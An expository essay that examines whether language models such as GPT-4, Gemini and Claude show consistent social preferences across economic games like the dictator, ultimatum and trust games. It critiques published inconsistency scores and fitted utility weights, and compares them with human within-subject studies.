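# Cross-game inconsistency in language models: whether fairness in one setting carries over to another

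## The games, and what fairness means in each

In 2024, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro split a sum of money evenly, in many runs, with a player who had no say. When the other player could refuse the split and leave both with nothing, the model offered that player $90 to $99 out of $100 in many runs.

A language model shows cross-game inconsistency when it looks fair in one economic game and generous or selfish in another. A game here is a decision task with stated payoffs in which one player's choice affects what another receives. Economists have long used a handful of these games to study how people weigh their own gains against other people's, and researchers now run the same games on language models.

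Researchers use these games to look for a social preference, a stable way of weighing one's own payoff against other people's. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, defines the term by how people rank allocations of material payoffs to themselves and others. Most people have such a preference, according to *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025), a survey of the evidence that concludes purely self-interested subjects are a minority.

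A social preference is generalisable if researchers can estimate it in some settings and use it to predict choices in others. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran six games on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They fitted a utility function, which scores each outcome by what both players receive, and proposed using it to predict the models' behaviour in other settings. Such predictions need testing, and the results are hard to judge without knowing what each game rewards.

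### How a model plays

To run a game, a researcher types the rules into a prompt and asks the model for a choice. In one game, Mei and colleagues told the model to divide $100 with another player, who had no say in the split, and asked for a single dollar figure in square brackets so that software could extract it. They kept OpenAI's default instruction, which casts the model as a helpful assistant, and the default temperature, which controls how random the answers are. By default, they ran each scenario 30 times in separate sessions, so that no run had a record of another. The repeated runs give a spread of choices for each role.

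Language models play these games for imaginary money, and in people, whether the money is real can affect the results. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues ran two of the games with and without pay. Doubling the stakes in the paid games changed nothing, but the results of one game, the ultimatum game, did not replicate when players were unpaid. There is no obvious way to pay a chatbot, so there is no equivalent check for models.

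### The rules and the stakes

The stakes below come from MobLab, a classroom platform for economics experiments that supplied Mei and colleagues with records of 88,595 human players.

In the dictator game, one player divides $100 and the other must accept the split. Because the recipient cannot respond, economists usually interpret the gift as altruism, though Bartoš and Levely (2023) warn in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* that dislike of inequality and compliance with norms may also motivate giving.

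The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers some of the $100 to a responder, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Mei and colleagues asked the responder to name the lowest offer it would accept.

In the trust game, an investor starts with $100 and sends any part of it to a banker. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the banker can return any amount to the investor. If the investor sends $50, the banker then has $150 and the two hold $200 in total.

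In the public goods game, four players start with $20 each and choose how much to put into a common pot. Every player then receives an amount equal to half the pot, whether or not they contributed. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player, so the contributor loses 50 cents while the group as a whole gains a dollar. Everyone ends with $20 if nobody contributes, and with $40 if everyone contributes everything.

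In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose "push" (cooperate) or "pull" (defect) without seeing the other's choice. If both push, each gets $400. If both pull, each gets $300. If only one pulls, that player gets $700 and the other gets nothing. Pushing therefore costs a player $300 and gives the other $400, whatever the other does. In the MobLab version the pair play five rounds, so even a selfish player has some reason to push early if it expects the other to push in return.

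The games are easier to compare if we consider four pure types of player. A selfish player cares only about its own payoff. An efficiency-seeking player wants the largest total payoff, regardless of who gets it. An equality-seeking player wants the payoffs to be as close as possible. An altruistic player cares only about what others receive. Real players presumably mix these motives, but the pure types would act as follows.

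| Role | Selfish | Efficiency-seeking | Equality-seeking | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Gives $0 | Any split will do: the total is always $100 | Gives $50 | Gives $100 |
| Ultimatum proposer | Makes the lowest offer worth the risk of refusal | Makes the offer likeliest to win acceptance | Offers $50 | Offers $100 |
| Ultimatum responder | Accepts $1 | Accepts anything | Demands $50 | Accepts anything |
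| Trust investor | Sends $0, unless it expects to get back more than it sends | Sends $100 | Depends on the expected return; $25 if it expects none | Sends $100 |
| Trust banker, after receiving a $50 investment | Returns $0 | Any return will do: the total is always $200 | Returns $50 | Returns $150 |
| Public goods | Contributes $0 | Contributes $20 | Contributes what it expects the others to | Contributes $20 |
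| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Pulls | Pushes | Does what it expects the other to do | Pushes |

This table has no "fairness" column because people use the word too loosely. For example, after a $50 investment, the investor has $50 left and the banker has $150, so returning $50 leaves both with $100. But a banker might also think it fair to return $75, which splits the tripled money evenly, or $100, which repays the original stake and half the profit. GPT-4 mostly followed one of these last two rules, both of which leave the investor much richer than the banker.

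### One act, several motives

A dictator who gives away $50 is $50 poorer for it. A proposer who offers $50 may not have given up anything.

In the MobLab records, fewer than a fifth of the human responders would accept $1, so a proposer who offers $1 to keep $99 earns less than $20 on average. GPT-4 offered $50 in every run, which earns $45.98 on average against the same responders. The human proposers averaged $33.51. An even split was therefore an excellent choice for a selfish player, as well as the obvious one for a player who cared about equality.

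Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave exactly $50 in both the dictator and ultimatum games. The weighting that best explains its dictator gift values both players' payoffs equally, while the one that best explains its ultimatum offer is purely selfish. But the ultimatum offer doesn't establish pure selfishness, because any weighting that puts 60% or more on the proposer's own payoff explains it equally well to two decimal places.

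Economists found the same problem in people. When Forsythe and colleagues paid their subjects, the dictator and ultimatum games produced significantly different outcomes, and the researchers concluded that fairness alone could not explain their subjects' behavior. If it could, removing the responder's veto should not have changed the outcomes.

The responder's choice is just as ambiguous. A player who would accept $1 might be selfish, because $1 is better than nothing; efficiency-seeking, because rejection destroys $100; or altruistic, because rejection hurts the proposer. GPT-4's most common answer in this role was $1, which on its own rules out a strong preference for equality but very little else.

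### One motive, several acts

The same motive can also produce different behaviour when the investor's expectations of the banker differ, which is why different behaviour in different games is weak evidence of anything. A selfish investor sends nothing to a banker it believes to be selfish. But the MobLab bankers returned about $59 on an investment of $50, so a selfish investor that knew this would send money.

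A player's motive can produce very different acts even when expectations are not the issue. Bartoš and Levely describe the leading model of inequality aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two players it comes to this:

utility = own payoff − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far oneself is ahead)

In the model, α is larger than β, meaning that people dislike being behind more than they dislike being ahead. A dictator with α = 1 and β = 0.3 keeps all $100, because giving away a dollar costs a dollar and narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth only 60 cents to the player. If the same player is a responder and is offered $30, accepting leaves the player $40 behind the proposer, for a utility of 30 − 40 = −10. Rejecting gives zero, so the player rejects this offer and any other below about $33.

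With the same α and β, this player looks miserly in the dictator game but gives up $30 over a point of fairness in the ultimatum game. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann explain that the results of dictator, ultimatum and trust games are by and large incompatible with self-interest, and that economists built models of this type to account for those results by allowing for other-regarding motives.

Even Gemini's two choices could, at a stretch, reflect a single preference for efficiency, meaning the largest total payout. A player with that preference is indifferent between all the dictator's options, so it could split the money evenly. In the ultimatum game, the same player should make the offer least likely to be refused, and $99 is among the safest offers. This is probably not the natural explanation of Gemini's behaviour, but two games are too few to rule it out.

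### Three things called inconsistency

The word "inconsistency" covers three findings that have different consequences for whether a model has a preference at all.

As the examples above show, a single preference often requires a model to behave differently in different games, so the difference between a $50 gift and a $90 offer is weak evidence of inconsistency. A model is inconsistent if no single preference could have produced all its choices. For example, a player might give away all $100 as dictator and then pull in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Giving everything away makes sense only for a player who values the other's dollar at least as highly as its own. Such a player should have pushed, because pushing costs it $300 and gives the other player $400 whichever card the other plays. No fixed weighting of the two payoffs leads to both choices.

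A model may also behave differently when researchers reword a game without changing its payoffs. When Mei and colleagues added a request to explain the choice, GPT-3.5's average gift as dictator rose from about $35 to $46. A player that cared only about payoffs would have no reason to change its gift, unless it was nearly indifferent between the options. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) question the robustness of earlier dictator-game results and use neutral variations of the prompt to measure behavior more reliably. Other researchers make use of this sensitivity. MobLab's *Using large language models to categorize strategic situations and decipher motivations* describes a method of varying the model's standing instructions to elicit particular styles of play and so learn about the motives behind human choices.

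Finally, a model may give different answers to the same prompt. GPT-3.5's gifts as dictator ranged from $20 to $80 over 30 sessions. Human choices vary too, but mostly because each person plays once and people differ, whereas these all came from one model. Variation around a single value could be a preference plus noise. GPT-4's answers as responder are harder to explain that way because they clustered at two values, $1 and $50. Of the four player types, only an equality-seeking one would demand $50, so averaging those sessions would describe a type of player that the model rarely matched in any one session.

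A model's choices, then, count against generalisable preferences only if no single preference fits them all. This is hard to show because in most of these games the best choice can depend on what a player expects the other to do, and researchers do not observe a model's expectations. Mei and colleagues score each choice by what it would earn against the human players in the MobLab records, which assumes that the model expects the other player to act like those humans. If the model instead expects responders to reject anything under $90, they will mistake a strange belief for a strange preference. The problem does not arise for the dictator, the banker or the ultimatum responder, because the other player cannot change the payoffs after they choose.

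A utility function with enough adjustable parameters could fit nearly any list of choices, including ones that no reader would call consistent, and it would then predict nothing about the next game. A test of generalisable preferences therefore needs a function that has few parameters and is chosen before anyone looks at the answers.

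## What the scores showed, and how consistent people are

In a 2024 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Mei and colleagues claimed that in every game, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 act as if they were maximising an average of their own payoff and the other player's. If so, both models have a simple social preference. The same year, largely the same team ran the games on more chatbots and scored each one on how differently it played from game to game. It is not clear what these scores measure.

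### One weight for all the games

The claim about GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rests on a short utility function:

utility = b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A player with b = 1 is purely selfish, a player with b = 0 is purely selfless, and a player with b = 0.5 wants the largest total. For each value of b, Mei and colleagues worked out the best choice against a partner drawn at random from the MobLab records. They then measured the proportion by which the chatbot's choices fell short of that best choice, and averaged the squares. Plotting this average against b gives a payoff curve, and its lowest point marks the weight b that fits the player best.

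Averaged over the games, GPT-4's curve is lowest at b = 0.5, with an error of 0.03. GPT-3.5's curve is also lowest at 0.5, and the human players' curve is lowest at 0.6. Taken alone, these averages seem to support the idea of a single preference across games.

The average combines different results, though. The best-fitting weight is 1, which is purely selfish, in the ultimatum game and close to 0.5 in the other games. Earnings also differ by game. Against human partners, GPT-4 would earn more than human players in the ultimatum game and less in the others, while its partners would do better in every role. As a banker holding $150 after a $50 investment, GPT-4 keeps about $61 on average, while human bankers keep about $91.

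Changes to the prompt also affected GPT-4's choices when the payoffs stayed the same, but only in some roles. As dictator, it gave $50 whether or not the prompt mentioned a game host, asked for an explanation or assigned it an occupation, so a researcher who tested only that game would have found its choices almost constant. It was much less consistent as ultimatum responder. It would accept $1 in most sessions when told to play as a mathematician, but demanded $50 in most when told to play as a legislator. It also demanded more on average when the prompt gave the proposer's gender, regardless of which gender it was.

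Mei and colleagues also found that the order of play mattered when a chatbot played one side of a game and then the other. After playing proposer, GPT-4 asked for less as responder, with the cluster of $50 demands moving towards $20 and the median demand falling to $15. Both chatbots invested more after they had played the banker, and returned more after they had played the investor. GPT-4's ultimatum offer stayed at $50 throughout.

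Mei and colleagues describe this part of their work as far from systematic, and they ran few sessions. The results still limit what we can conclude from the weight of 0.5, because they fitted it to a chatbot with no history in the game. A chatbot that has just played the other role may need a different weight.

### Seventeen versions, one score each

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, ran the same games on 17 versions of chatbots from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral that were available on July 31, 2024. They collected 50 valid responses per game from each. These models are now several generations old, so the results are not a guide to current products.

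On average, the newer flagship models were similar to the older ones. A weight of 0.5 fitted the chatbots best, and 0.6 fitted people best. Xie and colleagues also compared each player's curves from different games. Their inconsistency score is the mean absolute error between the curves, so a higher score means the curves are less alike.

They computed each score twice, using a more general utility function with a second parameter, the curvature r:

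utility = [b × (own payoff)^r + (1 − b) × (partner's payoff)^r]^(1/r)

At r = 1, this is the same as the function above, and only the weighted total counts. At r = 1/2, the function also rewards balance between the two players.

| Player | Score at r = 1 | Score at r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human players, pooled | 0.114 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o | 0.115 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.118 | 0.139 |
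| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.143 | 0.133 |

Xie and colleagues single out Gemini and Claude as more inconsistent than people. Claude's score is higher than the human score at both r = 1 and r = 1/2. At r = 1, Gemini's score is only 0.004 higher than the human score, and Llama's is higher than Gemini's. Gemini is in the middle of the table at r = 1 but has the worst score of the five at r = 1/2, even though the same choices are being scored.

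The comparison with people depends even more on the value of r. Two of the 17 versions have lower scores than the human players at r = 1, compared with seven at r = 1/2. The case that chatbots are less consistent than people is therefore much stronger at r = 1 than at r = 1/2. Economists commonly use both values, so neither is the correct one.

Xie and colleagues also don't give error bars for the scores. With 50 responses per game, some of the differences in the table must be due to chance, and readers can't tell from the published scores whether the gap between 0.115 and 0.118 is one of them.

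Versions of the same model can differ as much as models from different companies. At r = 1, the scores range from 0.096 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 0.205 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. OpenAI's January 2024 preview of GPT-4 scored 0.124, which is 0.028 above the June version. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the same size. A claim such as "GPT-4 is more consistent than Claude" therefore means little without the version dates.

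Newer or larger versions did not reliably score better. Mistral Large improved from 0.134 to 0.108 between its February and July releases, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored worse than all three Claude 3 models, including Haiku, the smallest. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also scored worse than the 8-billion-parameter version. If consistency improved with general capability, newer and larger models should have scored better more often.

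### What the fitted weights measure

Comparing the weight b across games shows where a model's preference changes. Xie and colleagues estimated these weights with a logit model, which assumes that a player is more likely to choose an option the higher its utility. Here are the estimates at r = 1 for the pooled human players and two of the chatbots.

| Role | Humans | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
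| Dictator | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Ultimatum proposer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| Ultimatum responder | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.647 |
| Trust investor | 0.535 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| Trust banker | 0.504 | 0.495 | 0.499 |
| Public goods | 0.526 | 0.502 | 0.606 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.571 |

GPT-4o appears to value both players equally as dictator and to become purely selfish when the other player gets a veto. The pooled human players make the same jump, from 0.517 to 1.000, and so do Llama, Claude and Mistral, which suggests that the jump isn't a real inconsistency.

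The older GPT-4's weight also jumped, from 0.500 to 1.000, even though it offered $50 in both games. Gemini split the money evenly as dictator and made very generous offers as proposer, yet its weight only moved from 0.498 to 0.503.

The rules of the games explain most of this. The veto makes $50 a good offer even for a selfish proposer, and the logit model cannot distinguish a proposer that prefers even splits from one that offers them to avoid refusal.

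The prisoner's dilemma is an even clearer case. Pushing costs a player $300 and gives the other $400, so a player with weight b is indifferent between the two cards when 300 × b = 400 × (1 − b), which gives b = 4/7, or about 0.571. Every estimate in the bottom row of the table is very close to that number.

The weights are close to 0.571 because, in the logit model, each extra dollar of weighted payoff multiplies the odds of a choice by about 2.7. At b = 0.5, pushing is worth $50 more than pulling, so the model predicts that the player will practically never pull. Any player who sometimes pushes and sometimes pulls must therefore get a weight very close to 0.571. The human players pushed 45% of the time and got 0.572. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated far more, pushing every time, but its weight was 0.566, only 0.006 lower.

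Something similar happens in the dictator game. At b = 0.5 and r = 1, all splits have the same utility because the total is always $100, so the fitted model gives each of the 101 whole-dollar splits a probability of about 1%. This is the model's best fit even for a chatbot that gives $50 every time. At r = 1/2, the same weight favours the even split, which is one reason to look at both versions.

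The dictator's weight also changes only slightly even when the gift changes a lot. The human average of 0.517 corresponds to a gift of about $26. By the same formula, a dictator who gave away only $10 on average would get a weight of about 0.55, which looks nearly neutral on a scale from 0 to 1, even though most people would call that dictator selfish.

The weights are useful for comparing two players in the same role, though a small difference in weight can reflect a large difference in behaviour. They are a poor guide to whether one player's preference has changed between roles, because a move from 0.5 to 1 may reflect only the addition of a veto.

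The inconsistency score does not use these logit estimates, but it has a related weakness, because a player with one fixed preference can have very different payoff curves in two games. A purely selfish player keeps everything as dictator but offers about $50 as proposer, and human responders would collect $46 of that on average. Judged by the selfless standard, b = 0, its error is 1.00 as dictator and 0.29 as proposer, so its inconsistency score will be well above zero even though its preference never changed. Only the part of a chatbot's score above what a perfectly consistent player would get in the same games is evidence of inconsistency.

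### Gemini's generous offers

Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices may show more clearly than its scores whether it was inconsistent. Xie and colleagues interpret the offers of $90 to $99 as altruism, but a preference for efficiency could also explain them.

Gemini's play in the prisoner's dilemma counts against reading it as either altruistic or efficiency-seeking, since both kinds of player should push. Gemini pushed only 60% of the time, the lowest rate of the five flagship models, while Llama, Claude and Mistral pushed in every session. Even pushing could be selfish, because the game lasts five rounds. Gemini also had the most selfish weight of the five in the public goods game.

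A single preference that might fit these choices is to weigh both payoffs equally but also value balance, which is the utility function with b = 0.5 and r = 1/2. A player with this preference would split the money evenly as dictator. It might also pull in the prisoner's dilemma if it expected the other player to pull, because it would rather both players get $300 than get nothing while the other gets $700.

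The ultimatum offers are harder to explain. This player values an accepted even split at 50 and an accepted offer of $95 at only about 36, so it would prefer to offer $95 only if it thought that more than a quarter of responders would refuse $50. About 8% of the human responders would have refused it. Gemini could still have had one preference if its beliefs about responders were quite strange. Noise could also explain the mismatch, since both the offers and the cards varied between sessions.

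The evidence isn't strong enough to settle the question, but I think the choices are stronger evidence against a single preference than the 0.004 gap between Gemini's score and the human score is.

### Why the human score is a poor benchmark

Pooling data from different people tends to lower the score, which makes them look more consistent. Xie and colleagues seem to expect a crowd to look less consistent than one chatbot, since they find it notable that Gemini and Claude score worse than people even though the human data come from a diverse population.

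Most of the people in the MobLab data contributed only one observation to a game's distribution, and the human payoff curve in each game is an average over everyone who played it. Suppose two games have the same payoffs, and Ann is selfish in the first and selfless in the second, while Bob does the opposite. Averaged together, they look half selfish and half selfless in both games. Their pooled curves match, so their inconsistency score is zero even though neither of them is consistent.

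In general, the gap between two averages is never larger than the average of the individual gaps. If the same population had played all the games, the average individual score would be at least 0.114 at r = 1, and it could be much higher. We therefore can't tell from the pooled figure whether Claude's 0.143 is better or worse than the typical person's score.

Each chatbot curve is also an average, taken over 50 separate sessions. But the chatbots' choices were much more concentrated than the human ones, so averaging usually hid less variation.

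### People who play several games

To measure how consistent individuals are across games, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, each play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a two-player public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Where a game had two roles, everyone made decisions in both. Participants learned the results only at the end, when the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen game.

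Blanco and colleagues used two of the games to measure each person's inequality aversion, as defined in Fehr and Schmidt's model. The lowest ultimatum offer a person would accept gave α, the dislike of being behind. The dictator game gave β, the dislike of being ahead. People chose between taking £20 and leaving the other player nothing, or having both players receive the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. Somebody who would give up the £20 once the equal payment reached £10 each has a β of about 0.5. The researchers excluded 11 people whose answers did not give clear values, which left 61.

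The model predicts that anyone with β above 0.5 will offer an even split in the ultimatum game. There were 33 such people, and 29 people offered an even split, which looks like a success. But they were largely the wrong people. Only 18 of the 33 made the predicted offer, and so did 11 of the 26 whose β was lower. (The researchers left out two people who offered more than half.)

The public goods game showed the same pattern. The model predicted that 20 people would contribute nothing, and 17 people contributed nothing, but 13 of the 20 people in the prediction did contribute. As in the Ann and Bob example, but now with real people and real money, anyone who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the preference carried over from one game to the next.

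In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the model predicted the number of defectors badly, but β was still related to individual choices. After seeing the first player cooperate, people could cooperate in return or take advantage by defecting. The model predicted that 20 people would defect, but 38 did. Of the 20 people with a low β, 16 defected, compared with 22 of the other 41.

These people's choices were partly consistent across games. Those who returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also tended to make higher ultimatum offers (a correlation of 0.49) and to contribute more to the public good (0.41). But the dictator choice had almost no relation to the ultimatum offer (0.13), and none to the lowest offer a person would accept (−0.03). A person's willingness to reject unfair offers apparently doesn't predict how fairly they treat others when they have all the power.

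Blanco and colleagues also counted how many people behaved consistently across four decisions: the ultimatum offer, the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma and the public contribution. Of the 61 people, nine were cooperative in all four and eleven were uncooperative in all four, for a total of 20. If the decisions had been unrelated, the overall rates imply a total of about eight. People were therefore more consistent than chance would predict, but two-thirds of them did not behave the same way in all four decisions.

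Other experiments have found more consistency. Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, observed the same people in two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game, a dictator game and a "faith game", and found that their behaviour was strongly consistent across the games. They left several months between games to make people less likely to carry over their earlier behaviour. People's behaviour also matched what they expected of others, so it is unclear how much of the consistency comes from preferences and how much from expectations.

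*Personality predicts social preferences* (Brocklebank, 2011) reports an experiment in which 67 people played 12 games for real money, twice within two weeks. Their choices in the same games were highly stable, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two occasions. This correlation measures consistency over time, not across games. But the 12 games and six questions about what others would do also reflected a single dimension, concern for other players' payoffs.

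The largest of these studies, *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017), covered more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. People who cooperated more in one game tended to cooperate more in others, which the researchers take as evidence of a stable inclination to cooperate. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* used a more varied set of ten situations, including trust, coordination, the division of labour and punishment, and its subjects also tended to behave consistently.

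Blanco and colleagues are much more pessimistic, partly because they set a harder test. A positive correlation means that people who cooperate more than others in one game tend to do so in the next, though they may act on different preferences in each. Blanco and colleagues asked whether a number measured in one game could predict what a particular person would do in another, and they concluded that such predictions are reliable only among games where the same motives dominate. It is hard to know beforehand which games those are.

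In *Cooperation in public goods games*, Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2019) had subjects play public goods games and two-option dilemmas as second movers, with the same three incentive structures in each task. A person's average level of cooperation in one task predicted their level in the other, but 28% of responses were unambiguous reversals of preference between the tasks. Different payoffs cannot explain those reversals, because the incentives matched.

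People seem to have a general tendency to cooperate that carries over from game to game but is too weak to predict many of their individual choices. A chatbot whose choices do not all fit one weight may be no less consistent than the people it is compared with.

The human correlations and the chatbot scores still measure different things. The correlations depend on how people rank against one another, while the inconsistency score compares one player's curves only with each other. A closer match to the human studies would test whether the chatbots that are most generous in one game are also the most generous in others. Gemini 1.5 Pro does not fit that pattern, since it made the most generous ultimatum offers of the five flagship models but was the least cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. To put people on the chatbots' scale, researchers would need to have each person play all of the roles,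 compute a separate score for each person, and then average the scores.

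## The same model in different games and roles

A high inconsistency score proves little by itself. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers compared a model's choices more directly by having it play two different games, or both sides of the same game. For some pairs of choices, we can work out which combinations would be incompatible with any stable preference.

### Giving the recipient a veto

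Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, had ten models play both dictator and ultimatum proposer. They adapted an earlier experiment in Northeast India, in which people divided between 20 and 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000. Each model answered up to 300 times per game at each stake. These are the shares the models gave away, averaged over the five stakes:

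| Model | Gift as dictator | Offer as ultimatum proposer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |

(The names come from the study's text. Its appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the models that the text calls GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.)

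DeepSeek-R1, Opus, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 offered more when the other player could refuse. A model with stable preferences can easily behave this way, because a low offer then risks refusal.

A model that gives the same amount whether or not the recipient can refuse might strongly prefer equal splits, or it might be ignoring the risk of refusal. The amount helps distinguish these explanations. Giving 50% in both games suggests a preference for equality, while giving 10% in both suggests that the model either overlooked the risk or treated refusal as unlikely.

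But the other five models mostly gave *more* as dictator, which is much harder to explain. Suppose a player prefers to give 40% as dictator. As proposer, the same player still prefers giving 40% to giving 20%, and the responder is at least as likely to accept 40%, so the player has no reason to offer less. This holds for any preference about payoffs, unless the player is indifferent between the splits or thinks responders refuse generous offers.

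GPT-4 offered less than half as much in the ultimatum game as it gave in the other game. A model that failed to distinguish between them would have given similar amounts in both, so Polachek and colleagues' suggestion that these models did so can't be quite right. The wording of the prompts is a likelier explanation. Both prompts state that the smallest possible offer earns the player the most money, but only the ultimatum prompt adds an argument that a sensible responder will accept anything above zero. A model that follows this argument will offer very little.

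The models were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. It began by telling the model to answer as if it were human, and in a second version of the ultimatum game the researchers repeated that instruction at the end. Kimi's offers rose by about 30 percentage points, enough to close the gap with its dictator gifts. GPT-4's rose by 15 points, which closed a little over half of its gap. The researchers didn't repeat the instruction in the dictator game, so we don't know whether the gifts would have risen too.

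Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most striking case. As proposer, it often gave away nearly everything in the 2024 battery, but here it offered 2% on average. Someone who had read only one of the two studies would have thought the model either very generous or very stingy.

Even within the dictator game, some models were erratic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave away half of 20 rupees, half of 200, a fifth of 2,000 and half of 200,000, and it gave the same share in every run at each of those stakes. The recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse, so beliefs about the other player cannot explain the dip. A preference could depend on the stake, but it is hard to think of a sensible one that would make the share fall and then recover.

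### Both sides of the ultimatum game

Because responders have nothing to guess, their demands say more about preferences than a proposer's offers do.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, collected 100 answers in each of five scenarios from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In every run, GPT-4o gave away $50 as dictator and was willing to accept $1 as responder. It seemed to favor equality when dividing the money but didn't insist on it when receiving an offer.

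However, a single preference fits both choices. A player that weighs both payoffs equally and values balance (b = 0.5 and r = 1/2) likes an even split best, but would still rather get $1 while the other player gets $99 than have both get nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, GPT-4o acts as if it dislikes being ahead and barely minds being behind, the reverse of what their model assumes about people.

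In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both sides of the ultimatum game, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. They told the model that it was either playing for itself or advising a person, and that its opponent was either a person or another AI. They sort the results into three modes. In "Spock mode" a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human mode" it proposes roughly fair splits and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode" it gives away considerably more than half.

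| Model | Average offer | Average minimum demand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Each of the six models demanded less, on average, than it offered. These choices are compatible, because a careful proposer offers extra in case the responder demands more than expected. The models that offered more also tended to demand more (rank correlation of about 0.77). Researchers look for this kind of consistency in people, but six models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

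Mistral and the small Llama have a more serious problem, because on average both proposed to keep less than the minimum they would accept from another player. Mistral offered 62% and kept 38%, but as responder it required at least 47%. The small Llama kept 32% and required at least 36%.

These averages mix several set-ups, but the small Llama did the same within one of them. When it advised a person who had $10 to split with another person, it recommended offering about 85%, according to the regression Araujo and Uhlig fitted to its answers. When it advised the responder, it recommended refusing anything below half. It therefore advised the proposer to keep only about 15% when an even split was available, even though it advised the responder to reject a share that small and leave both people with nothing.

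No belief about the responder can make these answers consistent. Even if the proposer expects a refusal of anything under 85%, it should prefer that refusal to an outcome it likes less. The best defence is that refusing an offer punishes the person who made it, while a proposer has nobody to punish. A preference that covers intentions as well as payoffs could therefore produce both answers, but one about payoffs alone could not.

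The models' stated reasons make "altruistic" a doubtful label. Araujo and Uhlig asked for a rationale with each answer, and the most common theme was the risk of refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to maximise the chance of getting anything. If that was its real reason, it recommended the offer because it expected the responder to reject a smaller one, rather than out of generosity. However, Araujo and Uhlig warn that the rationales do not reliably show how a model reached its answer.

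Offers varied greatly depending on who was playing. DeepSeek, GPT-5 mini and the small Llama offered less when they advised a person than when they played for themselves, and they offered more when the responder was a person. Valuing a person's money more than a machine's could explain both shifts. The larger Llama doesn't fit this explanation. With $10 to split, it gave away about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person, but it was no more generous to people than to other AIs. Gemma offered people about 24 percentage points less than it offered AIs.

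Araujo and Uhlig also estimate how much of the best achievable payoff each proposer gave up. They assume that a person accepts 25% or more, and that an AI accepts whatever the same model demanded on average as responder. A proposer that gives a person half keeps 50% when it could have kept 75%, so it forgoes a third of the achievable payoff. A proposer that offers a person 20% forgoes the whole payoff, because the person is assumed to reject the offer.

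This measure doesn't distinguish generous models from stingy ones. The larger Llama, playing for itself against another AI, gave up 96% of the payoff because it handed over nearly all the money. GPT-5 mini gave up about 60% against people, largely because many of its offers fell below the 25% line. The measure is more useful for checking whether a model can anticipate what a copy of itself will do. DeepSeek could not, at least when advising a person who was playing against an AI. It recommended offers below its own average demand in the AI's position, so it gave up 100% of the payoff.

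### Trust, once and repeatedly

Because a partner can reward generosity in later rounds, a player with a stable preference should be at least as generous in a repeated game as in a single-round game, unless it expects its partner to ignore its behavior.

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested this with a trust game on the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players start with 12 points, and the investor sends 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to the banker. They compared the results with data from 82 women who had played a similar game in a laboratory.

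In a single round, the chatbots sent about half their points, as people did. As receivers, they were more generous than people, returning 23% to 32% of what they held, compared with 17%.

With six rounds ahead of them, people doubled the share they returned in the opening round, to 34%, and ChatGPT-4 raised its share to 51%. Bard cut its share from roughly 27% to under 20%, even though it had more to gain from returning points. A preference about payoffs does not explain Bard's drop unless the player has odd beliefs, and the same is true of the models that offered less under threat of a veto.

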